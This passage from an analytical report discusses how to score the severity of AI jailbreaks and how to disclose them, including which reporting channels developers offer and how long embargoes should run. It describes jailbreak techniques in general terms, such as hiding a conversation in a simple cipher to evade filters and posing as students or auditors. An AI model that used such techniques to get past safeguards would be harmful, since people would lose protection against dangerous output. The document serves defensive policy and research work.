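| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
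| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to keep steering the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical, with capability gain setting both a minimum and a maximum. If the scores were simply added, a jailbreak that scores 1 for gain and 3 for everything else would total 10 out of 12, although it barely improves on existing tools. The maximum prevents such a jailbreak from being rated too high. The minimum is needed for a jailbreak that scores 3 for gain and 0 for everything else, which would total only 3 although it unlocks the model's full abilities for one purpose. Anthropic's draft rules out a high rating only when the gain is zero.

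The two scales also differ in what earns the top score for capability gain. Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts, and the Forum compares it with the output of the same model without safeguards. The Forum's definitions conflict for a weak model, because a jailbreak might remove all of its safeguards, which suggests a 3, and still offer nothing that existing tools don't, which suggests a 0. The score should presumably be 0, since the framework is meant for jailbreaks that go beyond what attackers can already do.

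The framework's example is a denial-of-service attack, which takes a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell these attacks, and less restricted models will help with them, so a jailbreak that produces an ordinary one scores 0 for capability gain. The jailbreak would score higher if it produced a better attack than the attacker could buy.

As an illustration, Amazon's jailbreak might score 1 for scope, 2 for deployment and 2 for discovery on the Forum's scale. If Anthropic's account is correct, capability gain is 0 and the other scores hardly matter. If the technique could have drawn out everything that Mythos 5 can do, the gain would be 3 and the total 8. The dispute in June was almost entirely about capability gain. With a shared scale, both sides would have known which test to run, although the scale would not have settled the dispute.

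The Forum advised against relying on version 1.0 yet and invited comments until 21 December 2026. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum also planned to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

### The counterfactual argument as a score

Two of the four criteria quantify the counterfactual argument. Capability gain covers the claim that attackers can already do the same thing by other means, and ease of discovery covers the claim that somebody else would soon find the method. An author who uses these scales to make either claim has to give a score that others can dispute.

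A jailbreak's score for capability gain can fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak, because the score depends on a comparison with existing tools, which change over time. The Frontier Model Forum noted in a February 2026 report on cyber risk that a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace. If a developer releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of better-protected models immediately offer less gain. For an open-weight model, the gain is close to zero once someone uploads an ablated copy.

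This is reasonable for judging one jailbreak, but it can go wrong if every developer relies on it. Suppose attackers can easily jailbreak five equally capable models. Each jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, because the attacker could use any of the other four models. If all five developers treat the 0 as a reason to do nothing, all five models remain easy to jailbreak. The Forum partly guards against this by stressing that a 0 does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should still deal with it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

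An easily found jailbreak scores higher because attackers may already have it, so the developer should fix it sooner. But publishing it adds less risk for the same reason. A researcher who used the total score to judge the risk of publishing would therefore be more cautious about jailbreaks that attackers are more likely to have already.

It would be better to score the jailbreak twice, as it stands now and as it would stand after publication, and compare the scores. Suppose a team of specialists has privately built a jailbreak that scores 3 for gain, 3 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery on the Forum's scale, a total of 7. Publishing the general idea might raise discovery to 2 and the total to 9. Publishing a prompt that anyone can paste into a chat window would raise both deployment and discovery to 3, for a total of 12. A similar prompt that is already on a popular forum scores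 12 before and after. That prompt is more urgent for the developer than the private jailbreak, but another paper about it would add almost nothing to its severity. These scores are also illustrative, but the method separates the effect of publishing an idea from that of publishing a tool.

Anthropic's wording makes such a calculation harder. Its draft gives the full discoverability score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 to one that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential. A simple trick that a trusted researcher has reported privately fits both descriptions. Her silence doesn't stop others from finding it independently, so a low score could lead a developer to delay fixing a weakness that somebody else is likely to find soon. Separate scores for how many people know a technique and how hard it is to find would avoid this.

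### Who does the scoring?

Most of these scores rely on judgement, and the people who know a jailbreak best usually have a stake in the result. A developer benefits if a jailbreak of its own model gets a low score, while an outside researcher may benefit from a high score because it makes the discovery look more important. In June, Anthropic ran the comparison that supported its own position. Amazon, which had raised the alarm, was also a large investor in Anthropic and later helped draft the scale.

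Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a severity scale will lack credibility if it is run by the companies whose models it rates, just as software ratings would if vendors controlled the ratings of their own flaws. It suggests moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project and admits bias. AI developers would still have to take part, because they hold much of the evidence, including the unrestricted versions of their models.

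CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from across the industry before anyone decides on a response. This could have shown officials Anthropic's comparison before they imposed controls. But the government was also a party to the dispute, and officials who have already restricted a model may not want to learn that they overreacted.

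CNAS's own four criteria include two useful refinements. One separates jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that last through a long conversation or keep an agent working on a task. The other covers how widely a jailbreak has spread, and distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing the exact prompt.

A simple experiment could show how much a jailbreak's severity score depends on who assigns it. Developers, outside researchers and officials could each score the same 30 reports without seeing one another's answers. If their scores were similar, the choice of assessor would matter less. If developers consistently scored jailbreaks of their own models lower than the other groups did, there would be a good case for having someone else do the scoring.

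### What the scores leave out

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has been used to rate software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, no longer uses the scores to set federal agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws. Jailbreak scores could have a similar weakness, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The model's developer can rate the jailbreak technique, but only the company using the model knows which systems the model can access.

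Both new scales cover only cyberattacks, so they would not apply to the kind of explosives advice that former Boko Haram members described. The classifiers that Anthropic describes alongside its scale don't cover fraud either, unless it involves malware or another cyberattack.

A security group called 0DIN has an older scale that covers illegal drugs and chemical and biological threats, among other subjects, as Thal (2026) explains in *JEF Framework Expansion*. It works on a different principle. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

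score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*R* + 0.30*F*),

where *V* is the share of AI vendors affected, *M* the share of models affected, *R* the share of harmful subjects to which the jailbreak can be adapted, and *F* a measure of how fully the models produce the prohibited content. A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces 80% of the content scores 6.95.

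This score measures how well a jailbreak defeats safeguards, but doesn't account for whether the attacker could have found the same answer in a library. It can also be too low for the most dangerous jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works perfectly on all three subjects but affects only one of the ten models scores 6.65, less than 0DIN's example, even if that model is the only one able to do real damage.

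Adding capability gain to such a scale would be harder in biology than in computing. An assessor can run an exploit on an isolated network and see whether existing tools do as well. Testing instructions for a pathogen in the same way could mean making it, so assessors would have to rely on written tests and expert opinion. They would also have to be careful when explaining a high score, because a detailed account of what the model added would reveal which of its answers were useful.

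## Who should be told first, and how long should they have?

A severity score can help a developer decide how quickly to fix a jailbreak, but only after somebody has reported it. There are established ways to report software flaws, but people who find jailbreaks often have to improvise. In August 2026, several of the largest AI companies had no suitable place to send a jailbreak report.

### How software researchers do it

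Coordinated disclosure normally has five steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many vendors, the finder can ask a coordinator for help.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and confirms that the flaw is real.
3. During the embargo, the finder keeps the technical details private.
4. The vendor writes a fix and gets it to users.
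5. The finder, the vendor or the coordinator publishes the details, usually crediting the finder.

The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports since 1988. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC staff check a report, decide whether to help, and then try to reach the vendor. They may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC discloses the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists.

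Without a deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it. CERT/CC adds that finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline is partly negotiable. Its staff may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

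Researchers can announce that they have reported a flaw while keeping its details under embargo. In July 2025, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The team would name the vendor and product and give the date the deadline expired (Willis, 2025). Someone who finds a jailbreak could do the same. Attackers would learn that the model has a weakness, which they probably assumed already, and the developer would find the report harder to ignore.

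### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met that deadline, another 30 days for users to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a single period of 90 days from the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed. That period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other people's software, announced a similar cut three days after Project Zero did. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduces the period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027.

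Both teams argue that AI has made rediscovery more likely, so flaws stay secret for less time. Anthropic says it is already seeing more rediscovery, though neither team gives a figure. Herr and colleagues measured a 20% chance that an Android flaw would be rediscovered within 90 days. If AI tripled the daily rate, that chance would rise to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and a 30-day embargo would carry the same 20% risk that a 90-day embargo used to.

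Silvanovich dropped the extra 30 days for a different reason. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping quiet after the patch gave users a false sense of secrecy.

A shorter embargo only helps if vendors also become faster. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden cut would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that companies would prioritize flaws with deadlines over more serious ones, and that some would stop trying to meet the deadlines. Project Zero is therefore shortening the period in stages. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

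The two teams disagree about severity. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how soon attackers will find it. Her argument is sound but incomplete, because a more serious flaw does more damage both when an attacker finds it during the embargo and when the finder publishes it before the fix. Severity therefore can't determine how long the embargo should be without an estimate of how fast the vendor can work.

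### What an embargo can achieve for an AI model

A hosted model with a single developer is the easiest case. Users have no patch to install, so the embargo only has to last until the developer has built and tested a new safeguard. Anthropic trained a new classifier and had Fable 5 back online within two and a half weeks of the suspension. The company was under unusual pressure, but this suggests that 90 days is generous for a jailbreak that a filter can block.

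It is harder to say when such a jailbreak is fixed, because close variants may still work and the finder can't inspect the change. Project Zero had the same difficulty with software that runs on a vendor's own servers. Silvanovich reports that her team often exchanged several messages about a single flaw before agreeing on whether the vendor had fixed it. The team will still track fixes, but the publication date no longer depends on whether the flaw is fixed. Setting the date in advance would avoid the same argument over jailbreaks. Before that date, the finder could try variants of the attack and report any that still worked. If many did, the finder could publish the result and withhold the prompts.

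One jailbreak often works on models from several companies. Suppose one developer needs 10 days to fix it, another needs 40, and a third never replies. A 45-day embargo protects users of the first two. Waiting for all three would mean never publishing, and publishing after the first fix would expose the second developer's users for 30 days. The finder therefore has to tell all the developers at about the same time and set a common deadline.

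Every additional person who knows about a weakness might reveal it. In October 2026 the PHP Foundation privately warned some organisations about two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic by accidentally breaking the PHP* reports that the warning spread to people who did not know it was confidential. One of them, a self-employed consultant, posted about the flaws after a contact assured him there was no embargo. Others leaked them too, and the foundation had to bring its announcement forward by a day. The research firm that found the PHP flaws had a second embargo leak in November, on a flaw in Java, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same afternoon.

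A jailbreak of hosted models is easier to keep secret than a flaw in PHP because far fewer people need to know about it. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of leaking (an invented figure), a secret shared with six developers would leak about 6% of the time, and one shared with 100 organisations about 63% of the time.

An embargo can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so private notice is most useful before release, when the developer can still change the model or decide not to release it. Notice after release can still help, because companies that host the model for customers can add filters. The same attack may also work on hosted models, as Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found when they tried attacks on gpt-oss-120b against GPT-5. A researcher who breaks an open-weight model should therefore test the attack on hosted models, if their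 terms allow it, and warn their developers first.

Once these people have had time to act, there is no later fix to wait for, so further delay helps only if others would be slow to rediscover the finding.

### Where can a researcher report a jailbreak?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the companies' reporting channels in August 2026. The strictest channels are for jailbreaks that get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The companies require researchers who use these channels to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal the findings.

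| Developer | Channel in August 2026 | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for CBRN | Bounty programme for accepted applicants | NDA; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, for cyberattacks | Programme for Fable 5, open to anyone but unpaid | No NDA; publication once the timing is coordinated; free to warn other vendors |
| OpenAI, for CBRN | Bounty programme for accepted applicants | NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
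| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal-complaint form in the product | No way to track a report or describe the method; no promise of action |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from vulnerability disclosure | None given for jailbreaks |
| xAI | Email address for model issues, outside the bounty programme | No stated commitment to respond |

Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to the xAI address himself in October 2025 and got only an automated reply. He says his screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether to wait, send more evidence or warn somebody else.

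Google says it has no disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did with their filters. Google may be right that nobody can quickly remove the underlying weakness, but that is a reason for a longer deadline or a smaller reward. A company still needs the report before it can start the long-term work. CERT/CC extends the embargo when repairs are slow.

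Legal fears may also keep companies quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help someone sue its developer for negligence. They add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused with frontier AI, but later dropped that position. Although the testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, it isn't evidence that any company left a report unanswered for that reason. A company that ignored a clear warning might also look worse in court than one that acted on it.

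Anthropic's two channels have very different terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the open one to outside pressure, because Anthropic launched it after the government forced Fable 5 offline over a reported jailbreak. The danger of the material may explain part of the difference, since a correct answer about a biological weapon stays harmful after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced it. That justifies keeping the answers secret, but not forbidding a researcher to say, after a fix, that the jailbreak existed.

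The NDAs also make it unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. A researcher should settle this before signing, because the second company's users could otherwise stay exposed for as long as the NDA lasts. CERT/CC advises people who find software flaws to consider the legal implications of an NDA before reporting them. CISA and four allied cybersecurity agencies advise vendors against imposing blanket NDAs, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026).

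Anthropic's new deadlines have not changed this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that they cover flaws Anthropic reports to others, but generally not those outsiders report to Anthropic. From January, the company will normally give another vendor 30 days before publishing a serious software flaw. Under its August terms for CBRN jailbreaks, it could keep an outsider's finding secret permanently. Google's position is similarly one-sided, since Project Zero sets deadlines for other vendors while Google excludes jailbreaks of its own models. Jailbreaks are harder to fix than most software flaws, but that can't explain an indefinite embargo.

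### One jailbreak, three companies

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes a jailbreak that hides the conversation in a simple code, so that it looks like gibberish to the developer's filters. The jailbreak worked to varying degrees on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thomas Rivasseau, of McGill University, tried to warn the three companies and kept a record of what happened.

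He wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but received no meaningful feedback and found no other channel for reporting jailbreaks. He then emailed individual researchers whose addresses were on Anthropic's papers. One answered, took a detailed report and promised to pass it to the right teams.

OpenAI did much better. Rivasseau filed a report through its content form on 20 May and had useful replies within days. He sent a full transcript of the jailbreak and an explanation, which the support staff forwarded to the responsible teams. An ordinary form can work if somebody reads the reports and knows where to send them, and OpenAI did not need a bounty programme or an NDA in this case.

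With Google, he used the reporting function inside Gemini twice on the same day, attaching details and screenshots, and received no reply.

Poor reporting channels are not limited to AI companies. According to Help Net Security, the agencies advise vendors in their guidance to keep vulnerability reports out of customer support, where staff may overlook them, and to acknowledge each one, ideally within two or three business days. CISA had recently learned this from its own mistake. A researcher who found its cloud keys in a public code repository sent nine emails without an answer, and the agency became aware of the problem only when a reporter asked about it.

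Rivasseau reported his findings to the companies on 20 May and, to give them time, held back the paper until September, more than 100 days later. Project Zero would not have waited that long. But he does not mention agreeing a date with any of the companies, so he seems to have decided on the embargo alone. He is still withholding his code until the attack no longer works, though this gives limited protection because AI agents can often rebuild a jailbreak from a paper's text.

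Some of the models did change. By 5 June, Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, does not let users turn off its reasoning, which Rivasseau had recommended to Anthropic as the simplest defence. He "would like to believe" that his report played a role, and it may have, but Anthropic could equally have planned the change before he wrote. He also expects the attack could still get past Fable 5's filters, even if the model then refuses, so this would be a partial fix.

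We can't tell from a single case how these companies usually treat reports. Rivasseau's attack also produced little usable detail on one of the Claude models. The companies may have given it a low priority for that reason, but in that case they could have told him so.

### A jailbreaker who kept quiet

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, usually publishes new jailbreaks immediately, but in July 2026 withheld a supposedly universal one, citing a fear of model bans. The fear was reasonable because the Fable 5 suspension had only recently ended.

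Researchers normally hold back a jailbreak because criminals might use it, but Pliny was worried about how governments would react. If others who find jailbreaks reason the same way, a heavy official response to one could lead people to report fewer of them. Governments and developers would then know less about how weak the safeguards are.

Keeping a jailbreak from the public also does not fix it. The developer needs a working example, and without a private report the weakness stays open until the developer or someone else finds it. If the finder keeps the jailbreak secret, outsiders cannot check a claim that it is universal. A third party could test it without publishing it, but Pliny would have needed a reason to trust that party.

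### Terms that researchers could accept

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs for full prompts and harmful answers, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. They would also let researchers report a weakness to governments and to other developers whose models share it. They want programmes to run all year and cover more kinds of harm, since some have lasted only a month or two and dealt with a single product.

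These changes would do the companies little harm beyond some embarrassment. The general idea of a jailbreak can still help an attacker if the fix is weak, so the waiting period matters even for a summary. But an NDA with no time limit gives the developer no reason to hurry, and it can drive away the people it is meant to attract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a user of the forum Hacker News who was interested in this kind of work but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. They also note that many jailbreakers publish on X.

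Some testers also worry about the law. Asking a model for harmful content usually breaks the developer's terms of use, even when the aim is to report the result. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that developers protect good-faith safety researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Protection from suspension matters because researchers can't test a hosted model without an account.

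Attackers already pose as researchers, so a safe harbour for everyone who claims to be testing safeguards would also protect attackers like those who told Gemini they were students or auditors. It can instead depend on conduct, for instance on whether the person reported the jailbreak promptly, kept the answers private and attacked nobody. The developer won't know this when its monitoring first flags an account, so it may still suspend a researcher, who will need a quick way to appeal.

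A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, but a law can go further. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, France has protected good-faith finders since 2016, provided they report only to its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. That condition would suit a cautious researcher with one finding, but not someone who wanted to warn five AI developers directly.

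### Should there be one place to report?

Developers can also warn each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and defences. This could spread a warning quickly without requiring whoever finds a jailbreak to contact every company. But a company that shares a jailbreak of its own model also tells its competitors that its safeguards failed, and outsiders can't see how often members share this information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on how much the agreement is used. Developers outside the Forum, including some makers of open-weight models, would need another source of warnings.

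Barton-Cooper and Gleave's larger proposal is an independent clearing house that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. Finders would submit a jailbreak once. The clearing house would grade it on a common scale and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would pay the finder a bounty funded by the developers and help the finder publish.

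In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. It gives people who find flaws a reporting route that no single AI company controls, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that it is at an early stage and that developers can choose not to engage. CERT/CC can also decline reports, and its staff may be short of time because AI tools are finding so many software flaws.

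According to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026), a system hosted by CISA took over the handling of these reports in September, replacing the platform CERT/CC had hosted since 2020. If FLARE-AI's reports now go through the new system, a government agency will be hosting them. Many finders won't mind, but someone who shares Pliny's fear of bans might.

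A clearing house would have other weaknesses. Its collection of working jailbreaks for many models would be very valuable to a thief. It could reduce the danger by deleting prompts after a fix and storing the most harmful answers separately, or not at all. Its income would come partly from the companies it graded, so it would need rules to stop them from influencing the scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to check submitters' identities. This would help keep criminals out, but it would put off people who work under a pseudonym, including some of the most skilled jailbreakers. CERT/CC, by contrast, will keep a finder's identity from the vendor on request.

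Gold Eagle, the US government's attempt at a clearing house for software flaws, suggests that expectations should be modest. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had promised too much, although the project could help organisations decide what to fix first.

Gleave and his co-author on the jailbreak proposal have an interest in better reporting channels, because they find and report jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, also tests models for developers. But his experience is relevant because, even with personal contacts at the companies, he found that they disputed the severity of findings, set their own timetables and did not guarantee that they would act. A clearing house could not force developers to act either, unless a law gave it that power, but it could set a publication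 date that they did not control.

It could also publish how long each developer took to fix the jailbreaks it received, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. Researchers now have to choose an embargo with hardly any public evidence of how long a fix takes. If the records showed that most fixes took two weeks, a 90-day embargo would be hard to defend, and a developer that asked for one would have to explain why it was so much slower than others.
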